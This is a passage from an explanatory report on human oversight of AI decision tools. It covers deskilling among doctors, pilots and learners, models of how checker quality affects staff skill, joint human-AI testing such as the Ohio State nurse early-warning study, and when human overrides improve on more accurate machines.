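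A Japanese study of doctors who also worked both with and without AI during the same period is more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that half the examination rooms at one hospital had the software, and that detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It was not randomised, and three years of added experience could have offset some loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies give reason to worry about deskilling but don't establish that it happens.

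### What pilots forget

To find out which flying skills fade, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. Only two said they ever practised with all of it off, but most could still scan the instruments and steer by hand reasonably well.

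They did worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. Without the computer that tracks the route, they had to follow their position on a chart and work out what came next. Seven of the 16 pilots were at least two nautical miles off at the point where they had to break off the landing, and only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter while the other altimeters in the cockpit still worked. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare their altimeter with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

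This matters for a final check, which depends more on noticing and diagnosing problems than on manual control. But Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so they could not show that automation caused the errors. That explanation is still plausible, because all 16 pilots recalled thorough training in navigating by radio beacon and none still practised it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors. Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may therefore keep more of their skill, although a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence.

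### Learning with AI from the start

Experienced staff can lose the skill to check, and trainees who always work with AI may never acquire it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. They were not significantly faster on average. The assistant impaired their debugging, the skill they would need to check AI-written code.

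The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and The Decoder reports that this apparently helped them understand the library. Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). But the engineers chose how to use it, so the stronger learners may simply have asked more questions.

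Two experiments with simpler material found similar effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 354 participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then took it away. Those participants then did worse on further problems, and gave up more often, than people who had never had the assistant. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised the students' practice scores by 48 percent but lowered their scores by 17 percent on a later exam taken without it. Trattner adds that a version of the AI tutor designed to support learning largely removed the harm.

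Some other experiments found no harm. Trattner describes a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI and showed no detectable loss of skill afterwards. In colonoscopy, AI may even help trainees learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. In each doctor's next 1,000 unaided examinations, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5 percent and the other group in 30.3 percent. With only three doctors in each group, one or two talented people could account for the gap, however many patients they examined. Still, a benefit is plausible, because software that marks a polyp the trainee has overlooked gives her feedback on her own search, whereas an assistant that writes code for her replaces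 her attempt.

These studies are small or short. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it, so nobody can yet tell whether AI erodes skill across a whole population.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan's model shows how skill could decline even in an organisation that plans well and cares about every error. In the model, an automated checker and trained people look for errors together. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to find while it is working, so each extra hour of practice prevents less harm. Practice still costs as much, so the organisation pays for less of it. People are then less skilled at finding errors when the checker fails.

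The formal version uses *d′*, the measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct work. Its square is the sum of three parts:

d′² = B + K + C

B is what people could detect without special training, K is the skill they gain from training and practice, and C is what the checker adds. When the checker fails, C falls to zero. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of correct results, then

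share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Φ reverses the Z used earlier, turning a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. Gan and Gan set B at 0.25 and compare checkers whose C is 2.25, 6.25 or 16.

These formulas show how the value of skill depends on the checker. Raising K from 2 to 3 lifts detection from 44 to 56 percent when there is no checker, and from 68 to 76 percent with the weakest of the three. With the best checker, the same improvement in skill lifts detection only from 99.6 to 99.7 percent. If m is the share of errors missed, the general condition is

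∂²m / ∂K ∂C > 0

Skill lowers m, but the positive sign means that it lowers m by less as C grows. The condition always holds if the organisation accepts false alarms on more than about 2.3 percent of correct results. Under a stricter limit, skill and the checker can make each other more valuable, but only where together they detect fewer than half of the errors.

Gan and Gan then let an organisation choose how much practice and training to pay for. They assume that skill falls by 15 percent each period and that the organisation bears the full harm of every missed error. The table shows the result after the checker has worked for a long time.

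| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These percentages come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. In the model, people with no special training detect 12.6 percent of errors on their own, so the staff with the best checker have kept little of their advantage over beginners.

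The best checker is still worth having, because over a long run of working and failing periods, an organisation that uses it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent with the weakest checker. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent with the weakest. If errors are more common during failures, perhaps because a system update both breaks the checker and introduces new faults, the long-run average understates the danger.

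The organisation could instead set a minimum level of skill for its staff, such as being able to detect half of all errors when the checker fails. In the model, this adds about 15 percent to the organisation's costs with the best checker, but they are still less than half of what they would be with the weakest one. If real costs are anything like those in the model, setting a minimum looks better than refusing the better checker.

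The model also assumes that people and the checker contribute separate evidence. If they tend to miss the same errors, adding K and C overstates how much they detect together. Some tools also make expert judgement more valuable, so improving them need not reduce the incentive to practise.

### Why retraining comes too late

In the table, training takes effect in the next period, but real training often takes longer. In another example, Gan and Gan suppose that an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill per period, and starts training only when the checker fails. The training takes effect four periods later, so the organisation has to rely on existing skill for the present decision and the next three.

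An organisation that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729, so it is below the required level for three of the four decisions. To stay at or above it throughout, it needs

starting skill = required skill / (share kept per period)^(delay − 1) = 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

It therefore has to begin with 37 percent more skill than it needs on the first day. It would need more than twice the required level if training took eight periods to take effect. The reserve can be smaller if training is already under way, or if doing the work by hand during the failure restores skill quickly enough.

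### What regulators already require

Nuclear and aviation regulators require people to keep up their skills after they qualify. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for licensed reactor operators. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every licence holder also takes an operating test each year, and requalification includes annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

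Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This rule is easy to enforce, but it doesn't cover practice in navigation or in diagnosing faulty instruments, where Casner and colleagues found the more serious problems. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency would have difficulty determining how often pilots did so.

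The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent, trained people. Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

### Keeping people in practice

The simplest way to keep the skill is to schedule sessions without AI. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. This supports regular practice, although pilots who fly more may differ in other ways. The colonoscopy evidence is less clear. Doctors did nearly half of the Polish examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if the drop was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

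Patients can also receive worse care in AI-free sessions. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in 39.5 percent of examinations with AI and 31.9 percent before they had it, so 100 examinations without AI might leave about eight patients with a polyp that the doctor would otherwise have found. The experienced doctors showed no significant benefit from the AI, so a clinic could schedule AI-free sessions for them with little effect on detection. Where the work allows it, a person-first design, in which the doctor completes her own reading before seeing the software's output, could provide practice without giving up the AI's help. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves skill over the years. Trattner proposes a randomised comparison of designs that show the answer first or the evidence first, followed by a delayed test without AI.

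Simulation lets staff practise rare failures on demand without putting patients at risk, but it takes staff away from their work, and someone has to build realistic cases. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But practising a few familiar failures may not be enough. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in Casner's simulator than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that training may cover too narrow a set of failures, so a hospital should vary its cases and include some that staff have never seen.

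Rotation keeps part of the staff in full practice by having them work without the tool for weeks at a time. This might preserve diagnostic skill better than an occasional AI-free afternoon, but the work is slower, and staff start to lose practice again when they return to the tool. The evidence for rotation is mostly indirect and comes from studies of recent practice. A hospital that relies on rotation also needs enough practised people on every shift, including nights, because an outage can happen at any time.

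Periodic unaided tests show whether any of these remedies is working. Staff review new cases without the tool, including some with deliberately planted errors, and the organisation counts both misses and false alarms. Testing staff with the tool as well shows how much it contributes, but only repeated unaided tests show whether their skill is changing.

A small test can miss a slow decline. With 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′² at about 0.8 for staff in the middle row of the table. Their unaided d′² is 2.71, and detecting 90 percent of errors would require 8.56, so the test can show that they fall far short of that target. But it can't reliably detect the 0.37 they would lose in one period without practice or training. At two minutes per case, each test would already take a person more than six and a half hours, so it makes more sense to combine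 results across staff or over several periods than to judge one person by one score.

A hospital also needs a plan for when its staff fall below the required level. It could adopt the reactor operators' rule and have them work under supervision until they pass again. If the checker fails before then, staff can refer more of the doubtful cases for a second look. In the model, raising the accepted rate of false alarms from 5 to 20 percent of correct results increases detection at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent for the organisation with the best checker. If that is not enough, postponing the work may be safer than relying on a check that staff can no longer do well.

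## How should a design be tested with its users before deployment?

Penda Health learned only after launch that its clinicians often would not press a button to ask AI Consult for help. Developers can find many such problems earlier with a *joint test*, which measures how people and the machine perform together, both when the machine does well and when it does badly. Testing the algorithm alone, or reporting only a single average of its users' results, can make a dangerous design look good.

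### What an average hides

Suppose that nurses judge 85 percent of patients correctly without AI. With it, they judge 91 percent correctly when the AI is right and 45 percent when it is wrong. The AI is right about 90 percent of patients, so

average change = 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 40 = 1.4 percentage points

Average accuracy rises from 85 to 86.4 percent. Among 1,000 patients, the nurses judge 54 more correctly where the AI is right and 40 fewer where it is wrong. The higher average may not justify buying the software, because patients may come to more harm if those 40 include more emergencies than the 54. The gain also disappears once the AI is wrong about more than 13 percent of patients, which could easily happen at a hospital whose patients are sicker than the ones in the test.

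Testing the algorithm alone would show only that it is right 90 percent of the time. Nobody could predict from that figure, or from the nurses' 85 percent, how badly the nurses would do when the algorithm is wrong.

The way people and the machine share the work also matters. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulates an unmanned vehicle crossing a mined area. A drone films the road ahead, a person or an AI judges whether it is clear, and one of them picks the route. The study held technical performance constant and changed only the arrangement. In one version the person had to approve the AI's judgement, and in another the AI could overrule the person if it was clearly more confident. The arrangement significantly affected the results, and some combinations had results outside the range between those of the person alone and the AI alone.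 Enlarging the map, with the same density of mines, also changed how some arrangements compared with others. The people were simulated with sets of rules, so the study can't show which arrangement suits real operators, but it gives a reason to test the arrangement as well as the algorithm.

### The nurse early-warning study

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran one of the largest joint tests so far, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published it in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. As Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the task, participants monitored patients remotely and rated their concern for each one from 0 to 10. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the researchers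 compared four versions of it:

- no AI
- a prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

The researchers summarise the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. (Ohio State News puts the improvement at 50 to 60 percent.)

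These percentages measure how much better or worse participants separated emergency patients from other patients with AI than without it, not how many errors they made. Participants did well if they reported high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. As a simplified example, suppose nurses without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. If the AI widens the gap to 4.8, they do 60 percent better. If the gap shrinks to zero, they do 100 percent worse, because their ratings no longer separate the groups. At 120 percent worse, the gap is −0.6, which means they are more concerned about the other patients than about the emergency patients.

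The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own. When one of these cases came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Someone who had only tested the two separately would have expected each to make up for the other's weaknesses.

Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though they pointed to data that participants could compare with it. Annotations alone influenced judgement in a similar way to predictions, but less strongly. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State News that it overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. None of the four versions had a less prominent prediction, so the study can't separate the effect of the bar's prominence from that of the advice itself.

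Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that the AI changed how participants thought, and that participants were not simply handing over the decision. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. This is plausible, but these analyses are weaker evidence about how participants thought than the main result is about their ratings.

The size of the effect may be different on a hospital ward. Most participants were undergraduates with varying clinical training, and although the analysis accounted for experience, 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how well working nurses would resist a bad prediction. Participants could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, so they lacked the kind of evidence that Adam Hart had at the bedside in Henderson. The results probably apply better to a remote monitoring centre. With only ten cases, the worst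 figures must come from a few patients, whose unusual features could explain part of the drop.

### Reading the curve

The nurse study applies Joint Activity Testing, a method the same laboratory has developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes the method as measuring how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. A hospital could follow it in four steps.

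1. Choose cases that range from easy to very hard, including some that are hard for the machine but not for people.
2. Make sure that the machine's output ranges from good through mediocre to badly wrong.
3. Have the intended users work through the cases with and without the machine, and measure speed as well as accuracy.
4. Plot the joint result against the level of challenge, and look at where it falls and how steeply.

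The table gives invented results for two displays of the same prediction.

| Machine's prediction | Share of patients | Correct without AI | Correct with display A | Correct with display B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 84% | 92% | 88% |
| Unclear | 12% | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Wrong | 8% | 85% | 45% | 77% |
| Weighted average | | 83.6% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

Display A is slightly more accurate on average but far less accurate when the prediction is wrong. If the share of wrong predictions doubled to 16 percent, with correspondingly fewer right ones, accuracy with display A would fall to 83.0 percent, slightly below the 83.7 percent without AI. With display B it would still be 85.5 percent. A hospital should choose display B unless it is very sure how often the prediction will be wrong.

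The test should include a much higher share of wrong predictions than the 8 percent that occur in practice, or there will be too few to measure. The hospital can then weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs, but it should still report the results for each kind separately.

The curve can also suggest how accuracy might change beyond the tested cases. If accuracy declines gradually as the vital signs become more ambiguous, it may well continue to do so. A sudden drop is a warning of what *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, an Ohio State University page promoting the method to industry, calls brittleness. But a curve for ambiguous vital signs is little help in predicting what happens when a sensor is attached to the wrong patient, because that failure doesn't depend on how ambiguous the vital signs are.

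*Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), from TDAI, a data institute at Ohio State, describes two minimum requirements that researchers want for any deployment in safety-critical work. Developers should evaluate people and AI together, and they should do so both when the AI performs well and when it performs poorly. Both requirements seem right. In AI Frontiers, the researchers go further and call testing with people the only reliable way, for now, to predict real-world effects. To support that claim, they would need to compare test results with what later happened in live use, and they offer no such comparison.

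Joint tests are also slow and expensive. Most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. If 25 people each see two badly wrong predictions and together catch half of them, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent. The range is wider if some people are much better than others at catching wrong predictions.

### From watching the work to simulated failures

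A joint test works best as part of a longer sequence that starts before anyone builds a screen. The first step is task analysis, in which designers find out who will use the system, how people and machines will share the work, and which situations can arise. For this step, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends field observation and interviews with practitioners. In Henderson, observers might have noticed that staff treated a sepsis flag as an instruction, and that nurses learn things at the bedside that never reach the record. For each dangerous error, the designers should be able to name the evidence that would let a person catch it, since asking someone to check is pointless otherwise.

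Next, a few users try rough versions of the screen, and the designers change it between rounds. Small groups are enough to find common problems. If a label confuses three users in ten, there is an 83 percent chance that it will confuse at least one of the first five. A hospital that buys its software can still test it before signing a contract. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists several ways to do this, including clinical scenarios that the hospital writes itself, usability tests, and a trial installation. The hospital's own scenarios are useful alongside a vendor's demonstration, since the vendor will naturally pick cases that the software handles well.

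Once the design is stable, users work with it in a simulation that contains planted machine failures. These should include wrong answers, missing alerts, late advice, out-of-date data and a complete outage. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that flight crews do not always react to a failure as designers anticipate, so specialists may have to put pilots in a simulator to find out how they react. They add that the aviation industry has no well-established document on how to validate these interactions, even after the 737 MAX accidents.

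The machine's failure rate in a simulation is hard to choose. If it fails in half the cases, participants become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. If it fails in 2 percent, each participant needs 50 cases on average to meet one failure. One compromise is to give every participant a long run of correct output, followed by one or two failures, and to recruit more participants. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also began with a run of correct suggestions.

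### Silent running and a supervised trial

In silent running, the software processes live data while staff work as usual without seeing its output. The hospital learns how accurate the software is on its own patients, how many alerts it would raise per shift, and whether its data arrive on time. It also gets a record of what staff decide without help, for later comparison. Silent running can't show how staff would respond to the output, since they don't see it. But it reveals real errors, which are better material for a simulation than invented ones, so it makes sense to start it before the simulations are finished.

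A small live trial follows, in which a few staff use the software for a limited time and a colleague who has not seen its output reviews their decisions before they take effect. The hospital decides beforehand what would make it stop the trial.

In health care, a 2022 guideline called DECIDE-AI sets out what researchers should report about such early trials. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers have to describe the intended users, how the system fits into patients' care, and what effect it should have. The checklist also suggests that they summarise the main safety measures and the human factors they evaluated. Two other guidelines cover larger trials. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that SPIRIT-AI applies to a trial's plan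 and CONSORT-AI to its report, including an analysis of the cases where errors occurred.

DECIDE-AI lists what researchers should disclose but sets no standard for how well a system must perform, so an honest report on a dangerous design could satisfy every item. According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the experts who wrote it disagreed about whether developers should modify a system during the evaluation. Changes can fix problems quickly, but they make it unclear which version produced the results. A hospital can avoid this problem by allowing changes in an early phase and then keeping the design fixed while it measures results.

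Live evaluations of the newest systems are still rare. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that can carry out several steps on its own, found 13 reports that met its criteria, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together in live practice.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Validation tests whether a finished design is good enough. Medical device makers do it before sale, usually under simulated conditions. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks them to recruit people who resemble the real users and to test the critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. The agency recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users.

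A test with 15 users can reveal a badly designed control but is too small to show that a check is reliable. If one user in 20 would miss a certain error, there is a 46 percent chance that all 15 will catch it. Even if they all do, as many as 18 percent of users could still miss it, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Tests of this size are therefore better suited to finding confusing buttons than to studying automation bias, which requires measuring how often people go wrong.

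Nuclear power has a more demanding version called *integrated system validation*. Trained crews run the complete control room design in a full-scale simulator, through normal operation, equipment failures and emergencies. In its review guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the designers to state beforehand which measurements will determine whether the design passes. It also warns against test crews that include members of the design organisation or are picked because they are especially good.

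A hospital could borrow this idea by writing down its limits before the test, such as a maximum drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points when predictions are wrong. In the earlier table, display B would pass with a drop of 8 points, and display A would fail with a drop of 40. If the hospital set the limit after seeing the results, it might focus on display A's better average instead.

When to validate a design depends on how dangerous it is to test in live use. A nuclear plant has to validate its control room before operation because it cannot test an unproven one on a live reactor. A hospital can validate a design in simulation first, then use the supervised trial to check whether the result holds with real patients.

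### Measuring reliance instead of trust

Many developers ask users how much they trust a system. The answers can show whether staff are likely to use it, but not whether they will follow it at the right times. A nurse may trust software because it usually agrees with her, including when both are wrong. DECIDE-AI left out user trust because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI.

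Users show *appropriate reliance* when they follow advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this. A nurse who accepts every answer from software that is right 90 percent of the time will also be right 90 percent of the time, but she will never catch an error. Counting how often users agree with the software, or switch to its answer, has the same weakness.

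Raees and Papangelis describe two better measures, which apply when people answer once before seeing the advice and once after:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

The nurse who accepts everything scores 100 percent on the first measure and 0 percent on the second, relative self-reliance, which is the share of right answers a person keeps when the AI is wrong. This second measure matters most when the person is the final check. The dermatology physicians who saw a language model's answers with citations kept 31 of their 48 right answers when the model was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 65 percent.

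To calculate this measure, researchers need each person's first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected. But collecting it means that people must answer before they see the AI's answer. If the hospital plans to show the AI's answer immediately, the test measures a different and possibly safer design. The hospital should then compare people who see the AI's answer from the start with similar people who work on the same cases without it, as the nurse study did.

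### Effects that change with use

People's reliance on software can change as they get used to it, so a test on the first day may not show how they will use it over the first year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects that most trials mix together. Suppose a hospital could observe the same kind of nurse in four situations, three months after launch.

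| Before today | Today | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the software | Works without it | 80% |
| Never had the software | Works with it | 88% |
| Always had the software | Works with it | 83% |
| Always had the software | Works without it | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is what the software does for a first-time user, here 88 − 80 = 8 points. The *habituation effect* is what repeated use adds or takes away, here 83 − 88 = −5 points. Their sum is the *global effect*, the difference between always and never having the software, which is 3 points. The *skilling effect*, 76 − 80 = −4 points, is the loss of unaided skill that a hospital would notice during an outage.

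A one-day test would measure the 8 points and miss the rest. The signs of the two effects also suggest what to do. If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, staff need practice before they use the software on patients. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, as in the table, staff may be relying on the software too much or increasingly ignoring it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which.

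One proposed design for estimating all four effects assigns people at random to have the software throughout, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead randomise each decision, so the same nurse has the software for some patients and not for others. She therefore never gets fully used to it, and it may also influence the decisions she makes without it.

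Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a model in which people agree with the software more often the more they use it, whether or not it is right. Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time, full use eventually raises agreement by 10 percentage points, and the trial provides the software for half of all decisions. The trial then underestimates the long-run effect on average accuracy by 4 points. Growing automation bias raises the average here because it adds 10 points to accuracy in the 90 percent of cases where the software is right and removes 10 points in the rest. Even a long, well-designed trial can therefore mislead if it reports only the average.

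Their design needs many participants. In simulations of this model, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision only when there were more than about 830 participants, or about 175 if habituation was twice as strong. The median trial in their review had 89 participants. A single hospital will usually need a simpler approach, such as repeating the joint test after several months with new cases, along with a test of unaided skill.

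Few researchers have studied repeated use. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 examined repeated use, and 206 took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

### What "team" means in a published study

A hospital that can't run a large test may want to rely on other people's studies, but it then has to check whether they involved a comparable group of people. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full. Based on titles and abstracts, 74 had looked like core evidence about people working with AI. After the full reading, 36 of those no longer did, some because they only offered theory or did not describe who worked with whom.

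Of 27 studies of one person with one AI system, 14 described their results with terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination", so these terms don't reliably show whether a study tested a team. One study tested endoscopists who reviewed videos with AI support, which gives evidence about how a doctor takes advice. Another put physicians and nurses in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Of the two, only the team study can show whether colleagues speak up when the AI is wrong.

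Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This matters for a final check because a second nurse who has already seen the AI's flag is not an independent checker. Shi and colleagues chose the papers for variety, so their percentages don't describe the whole field. Their coders also often disagreed before the lead researcher settled the classification. Even so, before combining results, a reviewer should confirm that the studies involve similar relations between people and measure the outcome at the same level (person, team or organisation).

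The nurse study tested individuals at a screen, so it can't show whether a charge nurse, a bedside nurse and a physician would together have caught the misleading predictions. In Henderson, the charge nurse dismissed the bedside nurse's objection, but a physician acted on it. To learn how its own staff would handle such a disagreement, a hospital has to include all three roles in the simulation.

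### What no test before deployment can show

A test can include only failures that somebody thought of, and pilots sometimes have to handle others. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots intervened and prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and in more than 45 percent of those cases the crew had no checklist or defined procedure for the malfunction.

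Passing a test is also weak evidence about very rare errors because, like a clean audit sample, a test may include too few cases to reveal them. Participants know that someone is watching and don't have a full shift's worth of patients waiting, so they may check the software more carefully than they would at work. A test of a few weeks also can't show what staff will do after two years of using software that is almost always right.

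Morey, Rayo and Woods warn in AI Frontiers that fixing a failure found in testing can introduce new weaknesses and leaves the untested ones in place. They would prefer evaluations to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. The first of their laboratory's draft design principles is that a machine should show people how its model of the world differs from reality, even when it can't detect the difference itself. Sepsis software could come closer to this by listing the measurements it used, when staff took them, and which parts of the record it never reads.

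A simulation can test recovery from unexpected failures if it includes a few that the training did not cover and the designers did not prepare for. People outside the design team should write those cases and keep them secret, because a developer who has seen them will tune the software to pass. The hospital will need new cases whenever the model, the screen or the staffing changes, because the earlier test covered a different combination of people and machine.

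## Does a human check still help when the machine is more accurate?

A joint test can show that the machine makes fewer mistakes alone than with a person checking it. Whether to keep the check then depends on the cases where the person and the machine disagree, because the check can change the result only in those cases.

### When overriding helps

A person who overrides the machine corrects some of its errors and overturns some of its correct outputs. Overriding does more good than harm if

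errors corrected × harm avoided each time > correct outputs overturned × harm caused each time

Suppose a machine and a nurse separately judge whether each of 1,000 patients needs urgent care, and 500 of them do. The machine is right 95 percent of the time and the nurse 80 percent, both for patients who need urgent care and for those who don't. Their errors are independent.

| | Nurse right | Nurse wrong |
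|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 760 | 190 |
| Machine wrong | 40 | 10 |

The nurse and the machine disagree about 230 patients, and the machine is right about 190 of them, or 83 percent. If the nurse's answer always prevails, she corrects 40 of the machine's errors but introduces 190 new ones, so accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent.

She would be wrong in most disagreements even if she were right about all 50 patients the machine gets wrong. Her own 200 errors would all be on patients it gets right, so she would be right in 50 of 250 disagreements, or 20 percent.

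But she can still help if she overrides the machine only when she has information that it wasn't given, such as that the patient has a dialysis catheter. Suppose this is true in 30 of the 230 disagreements, and she is right in 24 of those 30. If she overrides only in those cases, she corrects 24 errors and adds 6, and accuracy rises from 95 to 96.8 percent.

Extra information helps only if the person weighs it well. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. The more successful judges seemed better at identifying the facts that mattered, though the sample was small.

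Whether the nurse should override the machine also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing an urgent patient is ten times as bad as an unnecessary examination, she should override a "not urgent" rating whenever her chance of being right is more than 1 in 11. In the example her chance is 17 percent, so she should override every time she disagrees. But if only 1 patient in 10 were urgent, doing so would correct 4 missed emergencies and lead to 171 unnecessary examinations. Her chance of being right would be about 2 percent, which is too low to justify routine overriding even with the tenfold difference in harm.

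### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

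The losses came from tasks in which people chose between set options (−0.27). Tasks in which they created something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19 that could have been chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but relative ability mattered more than the type of task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (−0.54).

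One of the experiments used an AI that was 73 percent accurate at two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. They identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

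Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory. The agents may also have made extraction errors that small audits missed.

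Averages like these don't show what people did when they disagreed with the machine. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examined this in seven clinical studies. Clinicians in all seven answered first, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. If people never depart from an answer on which they and the machine agree, then

accuracy together − machine's accuracy = share of machine errors corrected − share of correct outputs overturned

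When the machine is more accurate than the person, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if the person corrects the machine's errors more often than they overturn its correct outputs. This is the override condition when a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors overridden | Correct AI answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
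| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
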